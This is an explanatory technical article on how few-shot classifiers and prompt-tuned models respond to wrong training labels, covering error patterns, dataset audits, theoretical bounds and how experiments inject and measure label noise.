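# How Predictors Learned from Few Examples Respond to Wrong Labels

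## What counts as a wrong label, and what changes when examples are few?

In few-shot learning, a predictor learns a new task from a handful of labelled examples, commonly between one and sixteen per class. People use it where labels are expensive or the task is too new to have many, such as recognising a rare medical finding or sorting one company's own document types. Ordinary supervised learning also fits a predictor to labelled examples, but uses many more of them. Some of the training labels are nearly always wrong. A predictor with thousands of examples per class can often learn well despite a modest share of wrong labels, because the correct ones outnumber them in every class. When a class has only five examples, each label provides a fifth of the predictor's evidence about that class.

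### The parts of a few-shot task

A few-shot task is called N-way K-shot when it has N classes and K labelled examples of each. These N × K examples form the support set, which the predictor uses to classify unlabelled items called queries. A 5-way 5-shot task, a standard one in image research, has 25 labelled examples. Results vary with the examples drawn, so researchers report the average over many episodes, each with a randomly drawn support set and its queries. In the usual closed-set version, described in *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2026), every query belongs to one of the N classes.

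Most few-shot predictors start from a model already trained on a large amount of other data, and they differ in how much of that model the new examples change.

- Classifying on fixed features leaves the pretrained model alone. The model turns each item into a vector of numbers, and a simple rule does the rest. A prototype classifier averages the vectors of each class into one point, the prototype, and gives a query the class of the nearest prototype. A linear probe fits a linear classifier to the same vectors.
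- Fine-tuning continues the training on the support set, for all of the model's parameters or for a small added set. In prompt tuning of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, only a few vectors placed next to each class name change.
- In-context learning puts the labelled examples, or demonstrations, into the input of a language model together with the query. No parameter changes, so a wrong label affects only the predictions made from that input.

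Qu (2026), in *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling*, compared all three on text. One of the datasets, Banking77, sorts customers' messages to a bank into 77 kinds of request, so five examples of each make 385 labelled messages. The feature vectors had up to 4,096 dimensions. Few-shot work normally has far fewer examples than dimensions, and this matters for wrong labels, as explained below.

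### Sources and patterns of error

Here, a label error is a training label that differs from the correct one, whatever the cause. Some errors are slips. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on how language researchers treat disagreement between annotators, lists sloppiness, misread instructions and faults in the labelling software. Other errors occur because items are hard to judge. *Geometry-Aware Distillation for Prompt Tuning Biomedical Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists clinician disagreement and ambiguous findings, along with data-entry mistakes, as problems in assembling small medical image sets. Automatic labelling also introduces errors. The images in ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, came from web searches, and Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) observe in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that an image's single label typically comes from the search query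 that retrieved it. A developer may also take labels from a smaller and cheaper model, including its mistakes, and an attacker may alter labels on purpose.

For the predictor, the pattern of the errors matters more than their cause. Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision–Language Models*, use the standard notation, a transition matrix T whose entry T_jk is the probability that an item of true class k carries the label j. With η for the error rate, the fraction of training labels that are wrong, the common patterns look like this:

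- Symmetric errors spread evenly over the other classes. T_kk is 1 − η, and each of the other N − 1 entries in the column is η/(N − 1).
- Paired errors all go to one confusable class. T_kk is again 1 − η, and a single other entry is η.
- Outlier errors attach a class name to an item that belongs to none of the N classes. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) uses the more common term, open-set noise. The matrix has no column for such items.
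- Input-dependent errors fall on particular items. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) gives the reason for studying them: hard, ambiguous or degraded items are likelier to receive a wrong label than clear items of the same class.
- Adversarial errors are those that someone chose in order to do damage. They need not follow any probability distribution.

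How much damage a given η can do depends on the pattern of errors. In a 5-way task, the correct class remains, on average, the most common true class among examples with a given label until η reaches 80% for symmetric errors or 50% for paired errors.

### Error and disagreement

All of these definitions require the item to have a correct label, but many items have more than one defensible label. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) built a procedure to separate wrong labels from defensible ones. Their task was natural language inference, in which an annotator decides whether a statement is true, false or undecided given a short text. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence reason for every label. At least a month later, each annotator judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if nobody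 who had given it still accepted their own reason for it.

In one item, the text mentions that a newspaper's price for preprints (advertising inserts) might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and annotators judged the statement that preprints can cost as much as $5. Their answers included "true," "undecided" and "false." On second reading, all of them rejected the reasoning for "true," including the annotator who had given it. "Undecided" was kept because the text gives no upper limit. "False" is an awkward case. It counts as an error because the annotator who chose it withdrew it, yet two others found the reasoning sound.

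Of the 878 distinct labels on the 500 items, 129 failed the test, leaving an average of 1.5 per item. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had drawn the items from a collection already known for disagreement, so these figures are a poor guide to ordinary data. But the procedure shows that error and genuine disagreement occur together and that annotators can separate them, with about 41 hours of work each. In matters of taste, genuine disagreement may well be more common than error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences between AI answers, in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples and pure error accounted for less than a quarter of those cases.

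A support set usually holds only one label per item, so a contested item looks as certain as a clear one. Whether the contested item's label counts as wrong depends on the standard the checker applies.

### How many labels are wrong in practice

Recent audits found that about a tenth of the labels are wrong in two widely used datasets. For one of them, ImageNet, Volkov and colleagues had trained annotators relabel all 50,000 validation images from scratch and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the images had several valid labels, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. The estimate depends on who checks the labels and which images are included. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) excluded the images these annotators were unsure about and got 11.1%, while an earlier relabelling of the same images, ReaL, gave 15.7%. The two relabellings agree on whether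 the original label is right for only 86% of images. Guo also found that 0.8% of labels were wrong in the test set of CIFAR-10, a simpler benchmark with ten classes.

Those are labels used for scoring, and Volkov and colleagues make no claim about ImageNet's training images. For training labels, the best recent evidence comes from scanned documents. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, had a team inspect all 400,000 pages of a corpus of tobacco-litigation documents sorted into 16 types. The team found about 10.5% of the labels erroneous, and the rate was nearly the same in the training portion. These errors fit the patterns above well. About half of them (5.2% of the corpus) were pages that fit none of the 16 types, which makes them outliers. Another 3.8% belonged to a different type, and these errors had a clear direction, since 84% of the relabelled pages that had been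 marked as letters were memos. The remaining 1.5% fit two or more types, including the one assigned, which is closer to ambiguity than to error.

The average also hides a twentyfold spread. Résumés were wrong 1.5% of the time and letters 31%.

A small set of examples can have a higher or lower rate of wrong labels than the pool it comes from. Picking five clear examples by hand will probably give a lower rate, but picking examples for their difficulty may give a much higher one. Among the 1,892 ImageNet validation images that all 66 of Guo's standard classifiers got wrong, 61% had a wrong label. Two popular few-shot benchmarks, mini-ImageNet and tiered-ImageNet, take their images from ImageNet, and experimenters commonly treat the labels as clean before adding errors of their own. The true error rate in an experiment marked 0% is therefore probably somewhat higher.

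### Why an error rate describes a small set badly

Suppose that each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. The number of wrong labels among K examples of a class then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance that m of them are wrong is

C(K, m) · η^m · (1 − η)^(K − m),

where C(K, m) counts the ways of choosing m examples out of K. For K = 5 and η = 0.2, a class has no wrong label 33% of the time, one 41% of the time, and two 20% of the time. Adding up the terms for three, four and five gives 5.8%, the chance that most of the class's labels are wrong. The same sum for other sizes:

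| Examples of the class | Most labels wrong, η = 20% | Most labels wrong, η = 40% | Typical spread of the actual rate around 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | ±40 points |
| 5 | 5.8% | 32% | ±18 points |
| 16 | 0.15% | 14% | ±10 points |
| 100 | about 1 in 200 billion | 1.7% | ±4 points |

With 100 examples per class, "20% errors" fairly describes nearly every class. With five, it is an average over classes that mostly have higher or lower error rates. The chance that at least one class has mostly wrong labels also grows with the number of classes, and it reaches 26% in a 5-way task with five examples per class and 20% errors. In RVL-CDIP, if five pages are drawn at random from those labeled as letters, most of the five are mislabeled about 18% of the time, compared with about 1% at the corpus's average error rate.

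A predictor can sometimes still learn a class when most of its labels are wrong, depending on the pattern of errors. If three of a class's five labels are wrong through symmetric errors in a 5-way task, all three items come from the same wrong class only one time in sixteen, so the two correct examples are usually at least tied for the largest group. If the errors are paired, all three always come from the same class, and the label effectively belongs to that class. The table also assumes that errors are independent. An annotator who has misunderstood one class will get most of its examples wrong at once, so classes with mostly wrong labels are more common than the table suggests.

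Chance in how wrong labels are distributed is only part of the problem. *RNNP* (Mazumder, Singh and Namboodiri, 2020) spread wrong labels evenly over the classes of each episode, which removes most of that chance variation, and accuracy still fell more with fewer examples. On mini-ImageNet, with 20% of labels wrong, a prototype classifier lost 5.0 points of accuracy with five examples per class and 2.7 points with ten. With 40% wrong, it lost 15.9 and 10.3 points.

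### Why the remedies for large data have little to work with

Research on large datasets has produced two main kinds of remedy. One estimates how often each class is mislabeled as each other class (the matrix T) and corrects the training for it. Liang, Rangrej and colleagues (2022), in *Few-shot Learning with Noisy Labels*, call this estimation ill-posed when examples are few, and that seems right. A 5-way matrix has 20 free entries, but a 5-shot support set with 20% errors has only about five wrong labels from which to estimate them, and nobody knows which five. For Banking77 with five examples per class, T has 5,852 free entries and there are only 385 labels.

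The other family relies on the order in which neural networks learn. In a large dataset, a network fits the correct labels of a class early because they form a common pattern, and it memorises each wrong label later as an exception. Examples with a low training error early on are therefore probably labelled correctly, and these methods train mainly on those. Liang and colleagues warn that this order is unreliable when only a few samples are available. One reason is that when there are more feature dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can generally fit any labelling of the examples without a training mistake, so a wrong label need not stand out. There is also usually no spare set of checked labels for choosing settings. Qu, for instance, followed the normal practice of tuning classifiers by cross-validation inside the support set, where a wrong label distorts both the fit and the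 score used to judge it.

Mazumder and colleagues tested two methods of this second family, Co-Teaching+ and JoCoR, on mini-ImageNet with 40% label errors. With five examples per class, both reached about 59% accuracy, while a prototype-based method with no protection against wrong labels reached 65%. With ten, the two methods reached about 68% and the unprotected one 74%. Some of the gap may come from retraining the network on a support set of only 25 or 50 images, which the unprotected method does not do, but anyone using Co-Teaching+ or JoCoR would still lose that accuracy.

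More examples would not fix every labeling problem. Larson and Leach explain that automatic error detection fails on their corpus, even with 320,000 training pages, because the errors are frequent and run in a consistent direction. A model trained on them learns the wrong convention and becomes confident in it.

Wrong labels in a small set can be corrected when the information comes from outside the set. In *TecoPrompt*, Shao, Hua and colleagues (2026) tuned CLIP on 16 images per class and used CLIP's matching of images to class names to propose new labels. Their method replaced a label only if the proposal stayed the same, with high confidence, over several passes through the data. On a set of pet breeds with half of the labels wrong, it corrected 222 of 296 errors and made 6 correct labels wrong. CLIP had presumably learned a good deal about pet breeds before this tuning. The matching step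 also assumes that every class has equally many images. This was true here because Shao and colleagues drew 16 per class before flipping any labels, but it might not be true of a set whose labels were wrong from the start.

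## How far can one wrong label move a prediction?

For some simple predictors, the effect of one wrong label can be calculated exactly. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the k training examples closest to a query and gives the query their most common label, so each of those labels counts for 1/k of the vote. With k = 1, a wrong label decides the class of every query that lies closest to its example. With k = 5 and two classes, one wrong label among the five moves one vote from the example's true class to the other, which changes the prediction only if the true class would otherwise have won 3 to 2.

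*The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* (Drory, Avidan and colleagues, 2018) gives a general formula for the chance that the vote stays correct, which adds up the probabilities of all vote counts in which the right class comes first. Suppose a 5-way task has 40% label errors and a query's five neighbours all truly belong to its class. The right class wins outright 77% of the time if the errors are symmetric and 68% if they are paired, because symmetric errors are spread over four classes. A single neighbour's label would be right 60% of the time.

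Voting helps only if the wrong labels are scattered. Drory and colleagues changed 20% of the training labels in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and trained a neural network on them. When the wrong labels were spread at random, the network still classified nearly all test images correctly. When the same number of wrong labels were concentrated in groups of similar images, accuracy fell to about 80%. They give the example of an annotator who labels every poodle as a cat. A new poodle's neighbours then all have the wrong label, so a larger k does not help.

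A small support set also limits k. With five examples per class, a vote among six neighbours must include at least one from another class. In *Classification with imperfect training labels*, Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) proved that for two classes and symmetric errors, nearest-neighbour voting still approaches the best possible accuracy as the data grow, but k has to grow too, and the best k is larger than it would be with correct labels. They also point out that earlier work, which found the method fragile, had used small problems and small k, conditions that few-shot learning can't avoid.

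### Predictions that are weighted sums of labels

Ridge regression fits a linear function to fixed features, with a penalty λ on large coefficients. Write the two classes as +1 and −1, let X be the matrix whose rows are the training items' feature vectors x_i, and let y be the list of their labels. The score for a query x is then

f(x) = Σ w_i(x) · y_i, with w_i(x) = x′(X′X + λI)^(−1) x_i,

and the sign of the score gives the class. The weights depend on the features and on λ but not on any label. If label i is wrong, the score is off by exactly 2·w_i(x), whatever the other labels are. A whole vector of label errors e shifts the score by x′(X′X + λI)^(−1)X′e, so the errors pass through the same matrix as the labels themselves. The prediction reverses when the shift is larger than the score and has the opposite sign. (A later section covers the smallest number of label changes that achieves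 this.) Logistic regression and support vector machines also score a query by a weighted sum of labels, but their weights change when a label changes, so the same arithmetic is only approximate for them.

A constructed example shows the effect of λ and the number of examples. Every item has a feature vector of length 1 with two parts. The class part has squared length 0.2 and points in opposite directions for the two classes. The private part has squared length 0.8 and is unrelated to the class. It points in a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, at right angles to the private parts of the other training items. One label in five is wrong in each class.

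| Penalty λ | Weight of a label on its own item (10 examples) | Errors on new queries, 10 examples | Errors on new queries, 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.9% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.002% | almost none |

If all labels are correct, λ makes no difference here and the error rate is practically zero.

A query shares the class part with every training item, up to sign, and its private part overlaps slightly with each of theirs by chance. The class part gives each of n examples a weight of 0.2/(0.2n + 0.8 + λ). At λ = 0 this falls from 0.071 with ten examples to 0.019 with fifty, so any one label matters less. The weight from chance overlap is proportional to 1/(0.8 + λ), so it does not shrink as n grows, and with fifty examples it applies to ten wrong labels instead of two. That is why more data made predictions worse at λ = 0, and why λ should grow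 with the number of examples.

When λ is very large, the weights become proportional to the plain similarity x′x_i, and the regression is essentially a prototype classifier that compares the query's average similarity to each class. *An Average Classification Algorithm* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) shows that support vector machines also reduce to this averaging rule when the penalty is heavy enough.

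The example favors a large λ because its irrelevant variation is equally strong in all 100 directions. Real features may vary strongly in one irrelevant direction, such as lighting in photographs, and a small λ lets the regression discount it. The right λ therefore depends on the data, and choosing it by cross-validation has the weakness described earlier.

### One wrong label in a class average

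Suppose two classes lie on a line with true means at 0 and 1, with five labelled examples each, and every example is at the mean of its true class. If one of the five examples labelled as the first class really belongs to the second, the first prototype moves from 0 to (4 × 0 + 1)/5 = 0.2, and the boundary, halfway between the prototypes, moves from 0.5 to 0.6.

Suppose the queries of each class are normally distributed around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.25. The wrong label then raises the share of queries from the second class that fall on the wrong side of the boundary from 2.3% to 5.5%. The first class's error rate falls from 2.3% to 0.8%, so the average rises only to about 3.1%. The second class's own five labels are all correct, so checking them would not reveal why its accuracy dropped.

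With K examples per class, one wrong label moves the prototype by 1/K of the distance between the stray item and the mean of the other examples, and it moves the boundary by half that much. With ten examples per class, the boundary would move to 0.55. With one, the two prototypes would coincide. The shift also grows in proportion to the stray item's distance. With five examples per class, an outlier at position 3 would move the boundary to 0.8 and cause errors on 21% of second-class queries. Liang and colleagues attribute the sensitivity of prototype classifiers to this shift, which medians and learned weights are meant to limit (see the section on robust averaging).

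Wrong labels in one class can cancel wrong labels in the other. With one in each class, the prototypes sit at 0.2 and 0.8, the boundary returns to 0.5, and the average error rate returns to 2.3%. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson prove this in general: symmetric errors at rate η multiply the vector between the two class averages by exactly 1 − 2η without changing its direction, so the classifier does not change. But their result applies to the whole population of items. In a sample of ten labels, each wrong with probability 20%, the two classes have equal numbers of wrong labels only about a third of the time. Averaged over all possible draws, the error rate in the example is 5.5%. About 1.9 points of that come from the 3.3% of draws in which at least half of the ten labels are wrong and the prototypes coincide or change places.

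With more than one feature, the smaller gap also makes the boundary tilt further. Chance variation moves the prototypes in directions unrelated to the classes, and this movement does not shrink with the gap.

### How many more examples random errors demand

The gap is proportional to 1 − 2η, and the chance variation of an average of n examples is proportional to 1/√n. Keeping the ratio between them the same as with correct labels takes about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples.

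*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) shows how wrong labels raise the number of examples a learner needs when there are two classes. The learner has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and each label flips independently with the same probability η, which is below one half. The correct rule disagrees with the labels at rate η. A rule that is wrong on a fraction ε of items disagrees with the label on those items unless the label flipped, and on the rest only if the label flipped, so its total rate is η + ε(1 − 2η). The learner picks the rule with the fewest disagreements, so it needs enough examples to detect a difference of ε(1 − 2η). That number grows with the inverse square of the difference, so the wrong labels multiply it by roughly 1/(1 − 2η)².

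Their first bound also grew with 1/ε², whereas with correct labels the number of examples needed grows only with 1/ε. Later work reduced the growth to 1/ε for noisy labels too. According to *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise*, on the order of d/(ε(½ − η)²) examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do much better. Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the family of rules is. This bound contains the same noise factor, since ½ − η is half of 1 − 2η.

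With N classes and symmetric errors, the gap between two class averages shrinks to 1 − ηN/(N − 1). This is a milder loss, and the same reasoning gives a smaller factor:

| Error rate η | Examples needed, two classes | Examples needed, five classes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | × 1.6 | × 1.3 |
| 20% | × 2.8 | × 1.8 |
| 30% | × 6.3 | × 2.6 |
| 40% | × 25 | × 4 |

In a two-class task with 20% of labels wrong, five examples per class are about as useful as 1.8 correctly labelled examples per class. This is a rough guide, because the theorems describe how the number of examples needed grows and give little information about exact accuracy with so few examples.

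The factor also depends on assumptions that real labels often break, such as that nobody chose which labels are wrong. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) restates the classical contrast between random and adversarial errors. A learner can overcome random errors at any fixed rate below one half, but if an adversary picks the errors, the labels' error rate essentially sets a minimum for the predictor's error rate, however much data there is.

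Another assumption is that every item is equally likely to be mislabeled. Angluin and Laird give a counterexample with two kinds of item, both truly positive. One kind makes up 10% of the data and has 60% of its labels wrong, and the other makes up 90% and has 48% wrong. Fewer than half of all labels are wrong (49.2%), but most labels on the rarer kind are negative, so more examples only make the learner more confident in the wrong answer for that kind.

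Unequal class sizes also cause trouble. Cannings and colleagues studied linear discriminant analysis, which resembles a prototype classifier but also uses the spread and frequency of the classes. They proved that symmetric label errors leave its boundary parallel to the best one, but usually in the wrong place unless the classes are equally common. In one of their examples, 10% of items belong to the rarer class and 30% of labels are wrong. Their formula gives an error rate of 8.6% with unlimited data, compared with 7.0% for the best possible classifier. The classifier misses 84% of the rarer class, while the best one misses 54%. Standard few-shot tasks avoid this problem because they have equal class sizes by design, but a handful of examples collected as they come in may have unequal ones.

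### When ignoring label errors is close to the best option

If random errors mostly reduce the effective amount of data, there may be little point in correcting for them. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) works out when this is the case. For each input, it compares the most likely class's lead over each rival in the observed labels with its lead in the correct ones. The smallest ratio of observed to true lead, across all rivals, is the relative signal strength. Suppose an item certainly belongs to class 2, and annotators label such items class 2 60% of the time, class 1 30% and class 3 10%. The observed lead over the nearest rival is 0.3 and the true lead is 1, so the strength is 0.3. If the most common label is wrong, the strength is zero. For two classes with symmetric errors at rate η, the strength is 1 − 2η for every input. This follows from the formula in *Learning with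 Symmetric Label Noise* (2015), which gives the observed class probability as (1 − 2η)p + η, where p is the true probability.

Suppose the strength exceeds some value κ on all but a fraction γ of inputs. Zhu and colleagues show that a learner which minimises its mistakes on the given labels, as though they were all correct, ends up at most about

γ + (1/κ)·√(V/n)

above the lowest possible error rate, where V again measures the predictor's flexibility. They also show that no method can guarantee less than (1 − 1/N)γ plus a term of order (1/κ)·√(1/n) across all problems of this kind. On the fraction γ, the labels point to the wrong class or barely to the right one, and a method that sees only those labels has nothing else to go on. Elsewhere, errors slow the learning down by 1/κ², which is the familiar factor.

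For clear-cut classes, γ is zero as long as each class's correct label is its most common one. With ten classes and symmetric errors, that holds until 90% of labels are wrong. In the simulations, accuracy stayed near its best until about that point and then collapsed.

Two things limit how well this result applies to a small support set. First, the lower bound lacks the factor √V. A linear classifier on thousands of features has a large V, so with 25 examples the two bounds are far apart, which leaves room for a better method. Second, both bounds concern learners that have only the labelled data, so the theorem doesn't cover methods that use outside knowledge, such as the label correction by Shao and colleagues described earlier.

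The result also depends on what the learner minimises. Zhu and colleagues analyse a learner that minimises its number of mistakes, which is hard to do in practice, so most software minimises a smooth substitute such as logistic loss. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson describe a result by Long and Servedio, who built a data distribution on three points in the plane where such substitutes fail. A straight line separates the classes when the labels are correct, but with any nonzero rate of symmetric errors, logistic regression, support vector machines and boosting over such lines do no better than guessing, even with unlimited data. The class average avoids this problem, as do losses whose sum over all classes is the same for every prediction. But *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) states the guarantee for those losses only in the limit of infinite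 data, so it is of little use with five examples per class.

Three-point constructions are probably rare among real features, and there is good practical evidence for ignoring label errors. Zhu and colleagues fitted an ordinary logistic regression to the features of DINOv2, an image model pretrained without labels. On the worst set of human labels for CIFAR-10, 40% of which were wrong, it reached 95.7% accuracy, against 96.3% for the best specialised method they compared. On the harder CIFAR-100, logistic regression reached 83.2% against 73.8%. Some of that lead surely comes from better features, since the specialised methods did not start from DINOv2. A clearer result is that accuracy hardly fell as errors increased when the features stayed fixed, but fell steadily when a network was trained end to end on the same labels. All of these runs used tens of thousands of labelled images.

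### Memorising wrong labels, with and without harm

A network trained end to end deteriorates because it memorises the wrong labels, but memorising them is sometimes harmless. In the ridge example above, the regression with λ = 0 reproduced both wrong labels exactly and misclassified 4.9% of new queries. When the private parts are spread over 1,000 dimensions instead of 100, it still reproduces both wrong labels but misclassifies fewer than one new query in a million. With so many irrelevant directions, a new query almost never overlaps much with the two mislabelled items, so memorising their labels rarely affects the prediction. Researchers call this benign overfitting.

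Which of the two happens can depend on the number of examples. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, trained one small network only on labels from a weaker model. Each artificial item contained two class signals and a patch of random noise in 2,000 dimensions. Both signals were easy in 40% of items, both were hard in 30%, and the remaining 30% had one of each. The weaker model was linear and could not learn the hard signals, so it guessed on the hard-only items and got about half of them wrong. Its overall accuracy was 85.1%.

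- With 75 examples, the network fitted every training label, and its accuracy on new items stayed close to the weaker model's 85%. This is harmful overfitting.
- With 2,000 examples, it again fitted the training labels, wrong ones included, but its accuracy on new items rose above the weaker model's. This is benign overfitting.
- With 20,000 examples, it was almost perfect on new items early in training, before it had fitted the wrong labels. Further training raised its accuracy on the training labels and lowered it on new items.

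The improvement came from the items with both signals. The weaker model used the easy signal to label them correctly, and the network could then learn the hard signal from those labels. On items with only the hard signal, right and wrong labels roughly cancelled out. With 75 examples, about 22 items carried both signals, and what the network learned from them was too weak to outweigh the noise it memorised.

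Oh and colleagues proved that overfitting is benign when n·p²·s⁴/(σ⁴·d) is above one constant and harmful when it is below another. Here n is the number of examples, p the share of items with both signals, s the strength of the hard signal, σ the noise level and d the number of dimensions. They don't specify the constants, but in their experiment the quantity is about 0.5 for 75 examples and 13.5 for 2,000. Because s is raised to the fourth power, a hard signal twice as strong would need a sixteenth as many examples.

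The theorem covers one artificial data distribution and a network that starts from random parameters. A test on altered MNIST images, using labels from a weaker model that were about 86% correct, gave a similar but fainter pattern. The network reached 84.6% accuracy with 500 examples, 88.3% with 1,000 and 86.6% with 2,500. These are averages of five runs that varied by one to four points, so the rise at 1,000 is fairly convincing and the later decline less so. Where the threshold lies in real data is mostly unknown. A pretrained model already has strong features for many tasks, so it should need fewer examples to cross the threshold, but only if those features suit the task.

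## How is sensitivity to label error measured with few examples?

Most of the accuracy figures above come from one kind of experiment. In ordinary data nobody knows which labels are wrong, so researchers start from labels they trust and make some of them wrong on purpose. The standard test has these steps:

1. Draw an episode from a dataset with trusted labels, and leave the queries' labels unchanged.
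2. Choose an error pattern, such as symmetric or paired, and a number of wrong labels.
3. Change that many labels in the support set. For outlier errors, swap in items from outside the task instead.
4. Adapt the predictor to the corrupted support set without revealing which labels changed.
5. Score it on the queries.
6. Repeat over many episodes and several error rates, including zero, and plot average accuracy against the error rate.

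Liang and colleagues ran this test with 15 queries per class and 10,000 episodes for each setting. Several of their choices guard against misleading results. For paired errors, they drew a new pairing of classes in every episode so that a method could not learn the pairs in advance. They took outliers from 350 ImageNet classes outside both benchmarks, half for training and half for testing. Nearly all the methods shared one frozen feature extractor, so differences in accuracy among them come from the classifiers.

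Studies of prompt tuning tend to use more examples and far fewer repetitions. In *Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023) drew 16 images per class, changed 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the labels (an average of two, four or eight per class) and averaged the results over four training sets. Because order matters for demonstrations in a prompt, experimenters also corrupt the label at one position at a time. These tests all measure average damage, and measuring the damage from the worst possible choice of labels requires different tools, which a later section covers.

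### Turning the curve into a number

Let A(η) be the accuracy at label error rate η. The absolute drop is A(0) − A(η), in percentage points, and the relative loss is that drop divided by A(0). Predictors can fall in opposite orders on the two measures. If one predictor falls from 90% to 80% in a 5-way task and another falls from 60% to 52%, the first has the larger absolute drop (10 points against 8), but the second has the larger relative loss (about 13% against 11%).

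| | 90% → 80% | 60% → 52% |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 10 points | 8 points |
| Relative loss | 11% | 13% |
| Loss as a share of accuracy above chance (20%) | 14% | 20% |
| Growth in the number of mistakes | × 2 | × 1.2 |

The second predictor looks more robust by the first and last rows and less robust by the middle two. Someone who must correct every mistake by hand will care most about the last row. Readers can work out whichever measure they need from a table of A(0) and A(η).

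The area under the curve of accuracy against label error rate, divided by the width of the range of error rates, is the average accuracy over that range, so it depends on where the range ends. For the prototype classifier that Liang and colleagues tested on mini-ImageNet with symmetric errors, this average is 61% if the curve stops at 40% errors and 56% if it stops at 60%. Areas from studies with different ranges are therefore not comparable. A slow decline and a late collapse in accuracy can also produce the same area.

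These summaries all combine two kinds of harm. A wrong label misleads the predictor, and it also takes the place of a correct one, which would be a loss even if the predictor ignored the wrong label. Liang and colleagues separate the two with an oracle, a prototype classifier that drops every mislabelled example and averages the rest. With 40% symmetric errors and five examples per class, the ordinary prototype classifier fell 16.9 points, from 68.3% to 51.4%. The oracle, working from three correct examples per class, reached 62.6%. About 5.7 points of the drop therefore come from having fewer correct examples, and the other 11.2 from the wrong labels themselves. A method that only detects and ignores errors can hope to recover those 11.2 points.

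Liang and colleagues therefore also report how much of the gap to the oracle a method closes. With 40% paired errors, plain prototypes reached 47.8%, their own method 54.0% and the oracle 62.6%, so their method closed 42% of the gap.

A method could still beat the oracle, though, because the oracle discards mislabelled examples and never relabels them. A method that corrects labels, as Shao and colleagues do with CLIP's outside knowledge, might therefore do better. A predictor that is better than a prototype classifier could also beat the oracle without detecting any errors, so the fairest oracle uses the same predictor as the method under test.

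### Fixed or random numbers of errors

An experimenter who wants 20% wrong labels in a 5-shot task can change exactly one label in each class, or can change each label with probability 20%, so that the number of wrong labels varies. The two methods can give very different results. In the earlier example of two classes on a line, changing exactly one label in each class leaves the error rate on queries at 2.3%, which suggests that wrong labels have no effect, but changing each label with probability 20% raises the error rate to 5.5% on average.

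Li and colleagues object to fixed counts, and they avoided few-shot sets altogether for this reason. With 50% symmetric errors, a class with four examples can keep anywhere from none to four correct labels. Earlier studies, they write, had to fix the number at two to get stable results, which "violates the randomness of label noise." The arithmetic supports them. At 50% errors, only 37.5% of 4-shot classes have exactly two correct labels, and 6% have none at all. (An oracle that drops wrong labels has nothing left to learn from in those classes.)

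Some studies also rule out particular draws of wrong labels. Liang and colleagues don't allow a wrong class to tie with or outnumber the right one, on the grounds that nobody could then tell which class the label stands for. At 60% errors, two of a class's five examples are correct, so the three wrong ones must come from three different classes. With ordinary symmetric errors, this would happen only 37.5% of the time. Their 60% results are therefore for an easier problem than 60% symmetric errors would pose.

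Changing a fixed number of labels in every episode reduces the variation between episodes, so fewer episodes are needed, and it shows directly what a given number of wrong labels does. The experimenter can keep most of these advantages by changing exactly M labels, chosen at random from the whole support set, and measuring accuracy for each M from zero upwards. If errors are independent and equally likely for every item, accuracy at any error rate η is the average of these results, weighted by the binomial probability of each M. For 25 labels and η = 20%, M is between two and eight 93% of the time, so the test needs few values of M. Fixing the count separately for each class does not allow this conversion, because it leaves out cases where errors are spread unevenly across classes.

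Some error rates are also impossible to produce exactly in small sets. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) tested a prompt-tuning method on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, with one to 16 images per class and error rates from 12.5% to 75%. One image per class gives ten labels, and 12.5% of ten is 1.25. Accuracy did not always rise with more examples, although the paper concludes that the method steadily benefits from them. At 50% errors, accuracy fell from 28.3% with one image per class to 27.1% with two, and at 62.5% it fell from 42.4% with four to 38.5% with eight. The random choice of which labels to change is a likely reason.

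The error rate an experimenter sets may also differ from the rate in the data. In one case in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023), a nominal rate of 50% produced 44% wrong labels. Some programs cause a mismatch by redrawing labels from all N classes, including the right one. In a 5-way task, redrawing half of the labels this way makes only 40% of all labels wrong on average. Counting the wrong labels after corruption gives the actual rate.

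### Injected and natural errors

When experimenters inject errors, they have both the correct and the corrupted labels, so they can plot a full curve of performance against error rate and compare it with an oracle. But real errors cluster on hard items and between similar classes, and random label changes don't reproduce these patterns. Paired errors reproduce some of the confusion between similar classes, but not the clustering on hard items.

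Several prompt-tuning studies also test on Food101N, a set of food photographs whose labels came from the web with natural mistakes. In *Noise-Aware Few-Shot Learning through Bi-directional Multi-View Prompt Alignment*, Niu and Xue (2026) compared their method with an earlier one, NLPrompt, on both injected and natural errors. With 16 images per class, their method led by 15 points on a set of pet breeds with 75% symmetric errors, but by 0.4 points on Food101N. With four images per class, the lead on Food101N was 5.5 points. Large leads at extreme injected error rates are thus weak evidence about web labels, although these two tests also differ in subject and probably in error rate.

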